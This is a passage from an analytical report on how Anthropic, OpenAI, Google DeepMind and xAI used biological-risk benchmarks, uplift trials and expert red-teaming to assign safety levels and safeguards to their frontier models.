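| Questioning by an expert on novel weapons (ASL-4) | None; written judgement | Unlikely to help experts to a concerning degree | No separate finding |

These are mostly the scores of the finished models. The people who chose the safety levels saw the highest score from any snapshot on each test, so the results they saw may have been somewhat more worrying. Anthropic also keeps some biological thresholds and results secret because it considers them sensitive.

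Both Claude 4 models passed the VCT threshold, but this did not change either model's safety level because the test was used only to rule out risk. Anthropic called the test saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts. But there was still room for higher scores, as OpenAI's o3 got only 44%. Scores also varied among Anthropic's models, with Opus 4 slightly above Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 slightly below it. Anthropic could have set a second, higher threshold, but it would have had to work out what a score of 50% or 70% meant for the risk.

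Anthropic reported LAB-Bench results again for Claude Opus 4, just three months after it had stopped treating the test as a valid rule-out. It used the same threshold as before, human level on all four parts, and did not explain why it was reporting the test again. Opus 4 matched or beat people at troubleshooting procedures, working with DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. It missed the threshold only because it scored well below people at reading figures from scientific papers.

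This is poor evidence that a model is safe, because a dangerous model could easily miss a threshold that requires success on every part. A person with a science degree can often read a figure without help, so a model that reads figures poorly may still be useful for everything else. Anthropic also ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools, which an attacker could have, although it provided search on other knowledge tests.

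The two system cards are hard to reconcile on this test. Sonnet 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three of the four parts, and Anthropic described Sonnet 4's results as approaching the human baseline. That suggests Sonnet 3.7 had not reached human level on those parts when the company declared the test saturated. Perhaps Anthropic considered the scores close enough to human level that the test could no longer support a rule-out. If so, that reasoning applied even more strongly to Opus 4.

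### The 33 questions

The questions about biological weapons came from Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience and required written answers, not multiple-choice ones. Outside experts graded the answers against a rubric for each question and compared them with answers that three groups of people had given in summer 2024: novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field, and specialists with PhDs in it.

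Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 of the 33 questions (51.5%). If these are a random sample of the questions Deloitte could have asked, the standard error is √(0.515 × 0.485 ÷ 33), or about 8.7 percentage points, which is nearly three questions. The threshold of 27 questions is about three and a half standard errors above the result, so chance in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the gap.

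The grading, which Anthropic considered unreliable, is a bigger source of doubt. Anthropic reported 17 questions for Sonnet 3.7 in February, but listed 18 for the same model in the May system card. Even so, the graders would have had to wrongly mark down Opus 4 on ten questions for it to miss a threshold it should have reached.

Anthropic set the threshold at 27 questions on which the model matched or beat the experts, but the 17 it reported for Opus 4 were only those on which the model did better. Counting any ties would bring Opus 4 closer to the threshold.

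Whatever the right count is, both models got the same score on this test, so it can't explain why they were assigned different safety levels. Scores also hadn't risen since Sonnet 3.7, or even since the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 18.

### The planning trial

For Claude 4, Anthropic repeated its planning trial with groups of 8 to 10 people. Participants came from two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude without its safeguards and could use its extended thinking mode and research tools. Deloitte again graded the plans.

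The control group averaged 25% (±13 points), people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (±11), and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13). Anthropic calculated that scores were 1.70 times the control group's with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

Both results were below 2.8 times, the most that Anthropic considered acceptable. With a control group at 25%, that limit corresponds to an average of 70%, seven points above the average for people with Opus 4. No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 times, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the control group's. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative sign of significant added risk. A model could have reached this threshold if it meant an average score of 80%, as in the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not if it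 meant a gain of 80 points over the control group.

The results are imprecise because there were so few participants. Anthropic did not explain what its margins of 13 and 11 points measure. If they are standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores varied, a rough 95% range is about 1.7 to 3.6 times for Opus 4 and about 1.1 to 2.5 times for Sonnet 4. In that case, the true effect of Opus 4 could easily be above 2.8 times, while that of Sonnet 4 probably isn't. If the margins instead describe the uncertainty of the averages, both ranges are wider, and Sonnet 4's may also include 2.8.

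The rubric matters even more than the number of participants. Deloitte updated it after the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and rescoring the same plans lowered that model's improvement from about 2.1 times to 1.53. The threshold stayed at 2.8. If the update had the same proportional effect on Opus 4, its result of 2.53 would have been about 3.5 under the old rubric, well above the threshold. Nobody outside the company can check whether the effect was the same, and the new rubric may be more accurate. But since a change of rubric can move a result this much, 2.53 isn't safely below 2.8.

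Comparisons under the same rubric are more reliable. The improvement was 1.53 times with Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4. It was therefore slightly larger with Sonnet 4 than with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released at ASL-2, and much larger with Opus 4.

Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than the real task, which also requires materials, practical skill and persistence. It still applied thresholds similar to its real-world ones and described this as conservative, which is probably true to the extent that a good plan is easier to produce than a weapon. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

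### Why Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards

Opus 4 stayed below the planning trial's threshold, and all its critical errors remained. Anthropic's policy still supported ASL-3 because it put the burden of proof on the company. Under the version that took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently below a capability threshold to keep it at ASL-2. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. In the policy, Anthropic anticipated a substantial period in which models wouldn't be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company couldn't rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

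Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 because a result of 2.53 times was too close to 2.8, and other tests supported the same conclusion. Deloitte's specialists noted substantially more risk in some steps of acquiring a weapon. Several outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

Opus 4 also scored 83% on the first long virology task, above Anthropic's rule-in line of 80%. This was the only result that crossed a rule-in line, but Anthropic did not treat it as proof that the model had reached the capability threshold. It wrote only that the scores on the two tasks increased its concern. One reason for caution is that 83% was a best-of-five score. Another is that most of the gain over earlier models came from designing DNA sequences rather than planning laboratory work. Still, it's unclear what "rule-in" meant if a model could cross the line without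 being judged to have reached the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the decision similarly. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes him as denying that Anthropic knew the model to be risky, but saying "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

The test results may have mattered less for Opus 4 than this account suggests. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't found them necessary by then. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons: the company wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory, and it expected to need practice in running them. The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, adds that the policy allows the company to apply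 a higher standard when it isn't sure a model needs one. So Opus 4 might well have received ASL-3 safeguards even with less worrying scores. Still, the tests made it hard to justify weaker safeguards, and they gave Anthropic grounds for concluding that the model didn't need ASL-4.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first, they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations that needed the blocked material for legitimate work. It also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers, and it strengthened security against criminals and other non-state groups who might steal the model. Anthropic kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model hadn't reached the threshold.

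### Why Sonnet 4 did not

The release of Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 depended more directly on the tests, because Anthropic had to make the case that the model was far enough below the threshold. It cited the model's low result in the planning trial and Deloitte's finding that the model performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. It also noted that the model made only modest gains on the long virology tasks.

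None of this evidence came from a multiple-choice test. Sonnet 4 had passed the VCT threshold, and Anthropic had discounted LAB-Bench. Results on the 33 questions supported a rule-out for Sonnet 4, but equally for Opus 4.

Some of the evidence Anthropic did use has gaps. The planning trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model, so its result of 1.70 times may be too low. The company planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the decision. On the two virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule calls for additional evaluation. Anthropic correctly wrote that the model remained below the rule-in line, but a rule-out required a score below 50%.

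The case therefore rested largely on Sonnet 4's resemblance to Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged safe enough for ASL-2 while warning that the next model might be different. The comparison is reasonable if Sonnet 3.7 really was far from the threshold, and the best evidence for that was the critical mistakes in every participant's plan. But the plans people wrote with Opus 4 also contained critical mistakes, and Anthropic did not consider those enough to rule out the need for ASL-3.

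## OpenAI's decisions from GPT-4 to its first High rating in biology

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks online. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk.

OpenAI's public evidence on biological risk starts with the 2023 system card for GPT-4. Testers got the model to share information relevant to making biological threats. It was unclear whether GPT-4 gave people anything they couldn't have found online, and OpenAI later tried to find out with a human trial.

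### Levels defined in words

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which has four levels of risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The April 2025 revision, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only the top two levels and applies them to chemical and biological weapons.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
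|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | Removed |
| Medium | Meaningfully improves the ability of existing experts to create a known threat | Removed |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help to create a threat | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
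| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enables anyone at all to create a known threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention | Same, but without the part about "anyone" |

The 2025 revision narrowed the High level in one respect. In the 2023 version, a model could reach High by helping an expert develop even a weak novel threat. Help with a novel threat now counts only if the threat is highly dangerous, and it counts toward Critical rather than High.

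Neither version ties a level to a test score. In 2023, OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and left the details of testing to a scorecard that it planned to keep updating. The sample scorecard has placeholders such as "X% vs Y%" for results. Its CBRN entry lists three tests, all of which compare people using a search engine with people using both a search engine and GPT. None is a multiple-choice exam, although the cybersecurity entry includes one.

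Scores have a clearer role in the 2025 version. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance for the score on each automated test, though the framework doesn't include the figures. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, considers the test results along with all the other evidence. It can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, before it makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it isn't High without seeking more evidence. If a model reaches them, the group can decide that it has crossed the capability threshold or ask for more evidence first.

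### The human trial of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Participants had five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks about different organisms and processes so that no participant would end up with a complete plan.

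Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a 10-point scale, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. People with GPT-4 were no faster, and their answers were no more innovative.

These figures don't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

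None of the differences was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI made so many comparisons, possibly as many as 50 (five measures, five tasks and two groups). At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of 50 comparisons would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 made no difference, so OpenAI used a stricter threshold. Correcting for all 50 would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects.

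OpenAI doubted that statistical significance was the right standard. The usual methods guard against false alarms, but in judging whether a model is dangerous, missing a real effect could be much worse. The company also tried treating any answer that scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy as concerning. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

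OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and said it didn't know how much more access to information would be dangerous. It had also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it expected. Because bioterrorism is still rare, it reasoned that the barrier was more likely a lack of laboratory access or expertise.

### GPT-4o and o1

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, had a Low rating. The rating rose to Medium with the o1 series, whose models reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published in December, compares o1 with GPT-4o on many of the same tests. Four of these tests also appear in the cards for o3 and ChatGPT agent:

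| Test | Format | Human baseline | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Multiple-choice, single-select | Average 40% | About 41% | 59% | 59% | No higher than earlier models |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice | Median 57%, 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above 57%, below 80% | Above 57%, below 80% | Above 63%, below 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |
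| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | Open-ended | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below 42% | Below 42% | 43% at best, later revised to below 42% | Below 42% |
| Long questions on creating biological threats | Open-ended | None given | Often well below o1 | Good on four of five stages | Above 20% on all five | Above 20% on all five |
| Rating | | | Low | Medium | Below High | Treated as High |

The o1 card gives no human score for the virology questions. In April 2025, OpenAI published an average human score of 40%, which GPT-4o had already exceeded while rated Low. Gryphon Scientific helped create the other multiple-choice test, which covers practical knowledge that people gain by trying a procedure or knowing someone who has. GPT-4o and o1 beat the median expert on this test but not the experts' consensus score, which is presumably the score of their pooled answers. OpenAI also ran the biology questions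 from WMDP but left the result out of the card.

Most of the ten chemical and biological tests in the card were not multiple-choice. In one of these, 46 biology experts compared answers written by a version of o1 without safeguards to some of the best answers human experts had written using the internet. They judged o1's answer more accurate 75% of the time and easier to carry out in a laboratory 80% of the time. In another test, six experts used o1 for a week while answering long questions, and all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone.

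o1 did less well at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment. On BioLP-Bench, a short-answer test about laboratory procedures, it scored 33–34%, against an expert average of 38.4% and about 20% for GPT-4o. Specialists from the company Signature Science tried 34 scenarios involving novel weapons and rated 22 of them Medium and 12 Low.

OpenAI rated o1 Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It judged that the model did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. The company had inferred something similar from its human trial, and it may well have been right. But the same argument would apply to a model that answered every question correctly, so while OpenAI relied on it, no written exam could show that a model enabled novices to create a biological threat.

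The 2023 framework let OpenAI release any model rated Medium or below once its safeguards were in place. The company still strengthened its refusals and monitoring for CBRN weapons. It dropped the two lower levels in April 2025, saying they had played no operational part in its work under the framework.

### Why OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA

The original, multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA was no longer reassuring by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the model's system card, points out that o1-preview did at least as well as experts on the test, and disputes that this is evidence that the model couldn't meaningfully help a novice.

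For the December card, OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of the questions. The model reads a common procedure that contains a serious error, along with the laboratory result of following it, and has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI made the change because it considered open-ended questions harder and more realistic. They are more realistic because someone whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of explanations that is sure to include the right one.

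To set a baseline for the new version, OpenAI gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, whereas experts had averaged 79% on the multiple-choice version. The gap is large enough that the change in format probably explains much of it, although the two groups were different people and answered somewhat different questions. The scientists' consensus score was 57% in the o1 card and 54% in later ones, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

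o1 scored below both baselines. By removing the options, OpenAI had turned a test that models could already pass into one that could again provide rule-out evidence. Reed and colleagues, who criticise its reporting of the virology test, credit it with explaining this change very clearly.

### Deep research and o3

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, an early version of o3 that it had trained to search the web and write long reports. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates it Medium for CBRN weapons, the same as o1. But OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Two months earlier, it had treated the lack of hands-on skill as enough to rule out such help.

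Web access also made scores harder to interpret, because a model might find the answers to a published test online without being able to work them out. OpenAI calls this contamination and considers such scores artificially high. This is fair if the model has found an answer key, but a model that finds a scientific paper solving the problem could be just as useful to an attacker as one that works out the solution.

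OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025, a day after it updated the framework. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports only the four tests in the table, and Ho and Berg noted that its biology section was substantially shorter than those in the o1 and o3-mini cards. The card includes nothing similar to the week that six experts spent with o1 or the comparison of written answers.

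The long questions about creating biological threats were close to saturation. Versions of o3 and o4-mini without refusals scored above 20% on every stage, including ideation, where all the o1 models had done poorly. OpenAI didn't explain why it singled out 20%, or what score it would count as saturation.

Both models scored above the human average on the virology questions, as every earlier model had. o3 did no better than o1 in this single-select format, although the two later scored differently in SecureBio's stricter format. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI raised its lower comparison point from the median expert score, 57%, to the 80th percentile, 63%. Both models scored above 63% but did not beat the consensus score of 80%.

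The open-ended ProtocolQA was the exception. Every version of the two models scored below the experts' consensus, and only o3 with web access and without refusals beat the median expert, by 43% to 42%, a difference of about one of the 108 questions.

OpenAI decided that neither model had reached High. It repeated that its models were on the cusp and said it expected them to cross the threshold soon. OpenAI did not cite the ProtocolQA results as its reason for keeping the rating below High, though they are the most obvious one. The card doesn't include the indicative thresholds for any of the four tests, and Reed and colleagues found no concrete statement of what result would have changed the conclusion.

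Anthropic's policy would probably have led to a different decision about a model close to the threshold, because it required Anthropic to show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI relied on the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group. Because the rating stayed below High, OpenAI didn't have to produce the safeguards report that its framework requires for High models, though it did add some protections.

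### The first High rating

OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) that it was treating the agent as High in biology and chemistry. It described the decision as a precaution, and wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI attributed the new rating to an incremental improvement over models that were already close to the threshold. It argued that each recent gain might look minor, but several together could take a model over the threshold. Anthropic had called this problem frog-boiling two months earlier. OpenAI did not name any test score as the reason for the rating.

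The four automated tests gave little clear support for the High rating. With web access and without refusals, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It had the highest score on ProtocolQA but was still below the median expert. o3 had previously been the only model above that median, with 43%, but its score fell below it after OpenAI did more to remove contamination from the test. No model was therefore above the median expert on ProtocolQA when the rating rose. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* found that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities.

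The clearest signs of improvement came from SecureBio, which had eight of its staff try a version of the agent without refusals. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on tasks that required finding and combining several sources. On ten questions from World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, the agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

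SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison somewhat favours the agent. Still, if the agent had a 15% chance of getting each question right, as o3 did on average, it would get four or more right only about one time in twenty. The agent failed on 15 virology questions chosen the same way, which suggests that the improvement was mostly in searching the literature. It scored lower than o3 on two of SecureBio's private tests, apparently because the product had started giving quicker answers during testing.

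OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the agent. On average, they rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The need for practical skills had kept o1 below High, but OpenAI no longer considered it a sufficient reason for a lower rating.

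Because of the High rating, OpenAI needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before it could release the agent. It trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable instructions on dual-use topics. An automated system checks all of the agent's traffic for biology, and a second model decides whether the biological material is safe to show. OpenAI also bans users who try to create a biological threat and may report extreme cases to the police. It was developing a less restricted version for vetted users in fields such as biodefence.

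OpenAI also changed its view of the risk that its models could help experts. In the cards for o1 and o3, it had called this risk limited because experts already know so much. In July, it listed experts' use of its models to create or modify known threats as a second danger that it had to address before launch.

According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, this was the first time OpenAI's case for releasing a model depended on safeguards and not just on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities. The company had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year, which may have made it easier to act without conclusive evidence. OpenAI also treated its next major reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High, and the *GPT-5 System Card* compares that decision to the one about ChatGPT agent.

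## How Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Amazon used the scores

In Ho and Berg's June 2025 count, benchmarks made up 4 of Anthropic's 10 evaluations for Claude Opus 4 (40%), 2 of OpenAI's 4 for o3 and o4-mini (50%), and 4 of Google DeepMind's 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). These percentages come from small numbers and depend on how evaluations are counted. Ho and Berg treated the four parts of LAB-Bench as one evaluation, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 54% (7 of 13).

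A count of tests can't show which ones a developer relied on. Google DeepMind's evaluations included the highest share of benchmarks, but it based its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro on the only one that wasn't a benchmark. xAI had published no biological results when Ho and Berg wrote. Two months later it published some and cited benchmark scores as its reason for adding safeguards.

### Google's alert thresholds

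Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the first level for CBRN weapons if it can significantly assist someone with few resources, making them substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event than they would be without generative AI.

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that the gap between the two has to be wide enough to cover the time between tests. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google expects that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly, so Google also tests when it sees or expects an exceptional jump. In the May 2025 card, Google wrote that it could "assume" later models would stay below the critical level. In its June technical report, *Gemini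 2.5*, it wrote only that they were "unlikely" to reach it.

How wide the gap must be depends on how often Google tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Ho and Berg note that in an early version Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and that the February 2025 version seems to have no such figures.

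A result below the alert threshold can also let a developer skip later tests. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it did not repeat the CBRN tests because the March version had not reached the alert threshold. It did repeat some of the cybersecurity tests because the March version had reached an alert threshold there. Google responded to the cybersecurity alert by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, but it still released the model.

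Google did not publish its alert threshold for CBRN weapons or say whether it was a score. For automated AI research, it disclosed that the threshold was an average score across a set of tasks, set above human performance.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which critics quoted by Fortune (2025) considered a breach of the company's public commitments. The card and technical report that followed give results for six multiple-choice tests: an early version of VCT in single-select format, three parts of LAB-Bench (ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and SeqQA), and the biology and chemistry questions of WMDP. Google shuffled the answer options over 100 runs and averaged the scores, so that a model could not gain from a habit of picking the first option.

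Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on all six tests than the best earlier Gemini model, by a statistically significant margin. It presented the results in a chart beside those of its earlier models, but the chart had no expert scores and no line marking the score that would have caused concern.

Google describes the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. This is the usual argument for using low scores to rule out risk, and it lets a developer conclude little about a model that scores well. Google based its conclusion on open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Some were questions a novice might ask, and others would challenge someone with a PhD and many years of experience. Specialists judged whether the answers were accurate, complete and usable.

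They found the answers detailed and often accurate, and in some areas potentially actionable. Google still concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, because it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". A bottleneck stage is a step that is both very complex and crucial to an attack.

Google's reasoning resembles Anthropic's reliance on critical errors in its planning trials, since one step that an attacker can't complete is enough to stop an attack. But Google's critical level requires significant assistance, which a model could give without getting someone through every hard step. Google wrote that the model potentially lowered barriers at several stages and gave "incremental uplift" over web search.

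Google also pointed out that people could already get many of the same ideas from Gemini 2.0. This is a good reason to think that releasing 2.5 Pro would add little new risk, but it is irrelevant to whether 2.5 Pro had reached the critical level. Google defines that level by comparison with having no generative AI, so help that Gemini 2.0 could already give also counts.

Reed and colleagues later redrew the chart with expert scores added. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, given the margins of error. If Google had used the experts' score as its threshold, as Anthropic did for some tests, the six results would have offered little or no support for a rule-out. Google's conclusion didn't depend on these results, but readers of the original chart couldn't see how little reassurance they provided.

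One of the added baselines makes Gemini's score look more impressive than it is. Reed and colleagues point out that the virologists' 22.1% on VCT comes from the harder multiple-select format. Gemini was tested on the single-select version, on which random guessing among four options would score 25%. A fairer comparison is the 40% average that OpenAI reported for people on its single-select virology questions.

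### Google's first biological alert

On 1 August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think was exceptionally different from earlier versions, so the company ran its full set of evaluations. It was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons.

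Deep Think scored higher than the best earlier model on every multiple-choice test, but Google did not attribute the alert to those scores. It named expert red-teaming and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios covering what an attacker with few resources would need. Google then asked them how much the model would improve the attacker's chances and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web search in some parts of the process.

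The multiple-choice tests may have indirectly helped Google decide where to direct its experts. Google chose the red-teaming scenarios partly on the basis of early signs from its recurring evaluations, which include these tests. This would be a much more modest use of the tests than measuring risk.

Outside testers were less alarmed than Google's experts. In their interim results, the model's answers were sometimes specific and actionable, but occasionally contained mistakes that only an expert would notice. Such mistakes could stop an amateur but would be less of an obstacle to trained people, whom the critical level doesn't cover.

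The alert came only five weeks after Google's technical report, in which the company had considered it unlikely that any model developed before the next regular tests would reach the critical level. Google now wrote that it could not rule out that Deep Think had done so. An alert threshold is supposed to be well below the critical level, to give the company time to prepare. Deep Think was the first model to reach the alert threshold and might already have reached the critical level, so the alert may have come too late to give Google that time. Google did catch the problem before launch, because it had a rule about testing after exceptional jumps.

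Google released Deep Think with extra safeguards while it continued to study whether the model had reached the critical level. These safeguards included measures to block dangerous answers, monitoring how people used the model, and the ability to disable accounts. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the argument that the safeguards were enough.

### xAI's scores and refusal rates

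xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. It covers three biology tests: WMDP-Bio, the text-only part of VCT and BioLP-Bench, the test of laboratory procedures that OpenAI had used for o1. The table compares the results with those in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Both of the newer models did score about 90% on WMDP-Bio.

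| | Human experts | Grok 4 (developer / web version) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of card | | August 2025 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| WMDP-Bio | About 60% | 87% / 88% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| VCT | 22.1% | 60% / 71% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | 47% / 44% | Not reported | Not reported |
| xAI's description of the model's biology | | Expert-level, the area of highest concern | Below threshold | Below threshold |

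xAI tested the models without their safeguards. It wrote that Grok 4 was superhuman at identifying problems in biological procedures and virology experiments. The margin on BioLP-Bench is modest. The one on VCT is huge, but xAI didn't specify which question format it used, and the experts' 22.1% comes from the hard one. Grok 4's VCT score also differed by 11 points between the version for software developers and the consumer website, without any explanation from xAI. The choice of configuration therefore made more difference than a year of progress from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6 appears to have made.

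Because Grok 4's scores showed strong biological capabilities, xAI put filters on all its products to block detailed help with the critical steps in making a biological weapon. Unlike Google and Anthropic, it did not cite red-teaming by biologists or a human trial to support this decision. xAI cautioned that a high score meant a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". It judged the overall risk to be low with the safeguards in place.

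xAI used a different measure to decide whether Grok was fit for release. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model with any level of virology knowledge could meet this criterion, as long as it refused nearly all of those questions.

A limit of 1 in 20 is fairly lenient, because an attacker can ask again. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The rate can also vary between models. In xAI's broader refusal tests, which cover many kinds of crime, Grok 4 answered almost none of the requests it should have refused. Grok 4.1 answered 7% when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't, according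 to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

By April 2026, when xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it was assessing dangerous capabilities under a new policy, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. In the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI treats the biology tests as "safety-threshold evaluations" and concludes that both models are below the threshold, without stating what the threshold is.

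This is hard to reconcile with what xAI wrote about Grok 4. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* listed xAI among four developers that acknowledged their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. A year later, Grok 4.5 scored similarly on VCT and slightly higher on WMDP-Bio, yet xAI described its knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". The tests were not identical, since xAI gave Grok 4 only the text questions, but nothing in the published scores suggests that the newer models know less.

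If xAI's threshold applies to VCT, it must be higher than 67.4%, which is about three times the expert average. Anthropic set its threshold for the test at the expert average. A score below a threshold as high as xAI's is weak evidence that a model is safe. xAI concluded from the results only that the models offered limited uplift to "an already-trained actor". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were mostly worried about people with much less training, who have more to gain from a model's help.

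xAI did run some tests that weren't about recalling facts. On an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, Grok 4.5 identified the most important mistake in 87.0% of laboratory procedures. The scientists who took OpenAI's open-ended version had a median score of 42%, although the questions and grading may differ. xAI described tests like this one as "review triggers" and the result as a sign of broad scientific competence. It did not mention what the review consisted of or what it found. Grok 4.6 then scored lower, at 79.6%, while its score on the LAB-Bench multiple-choice questions rose from 71.1% to 80.7%. A developer that relied on either test alone would have got the opposite impression of whether the new model was better at practical biology.

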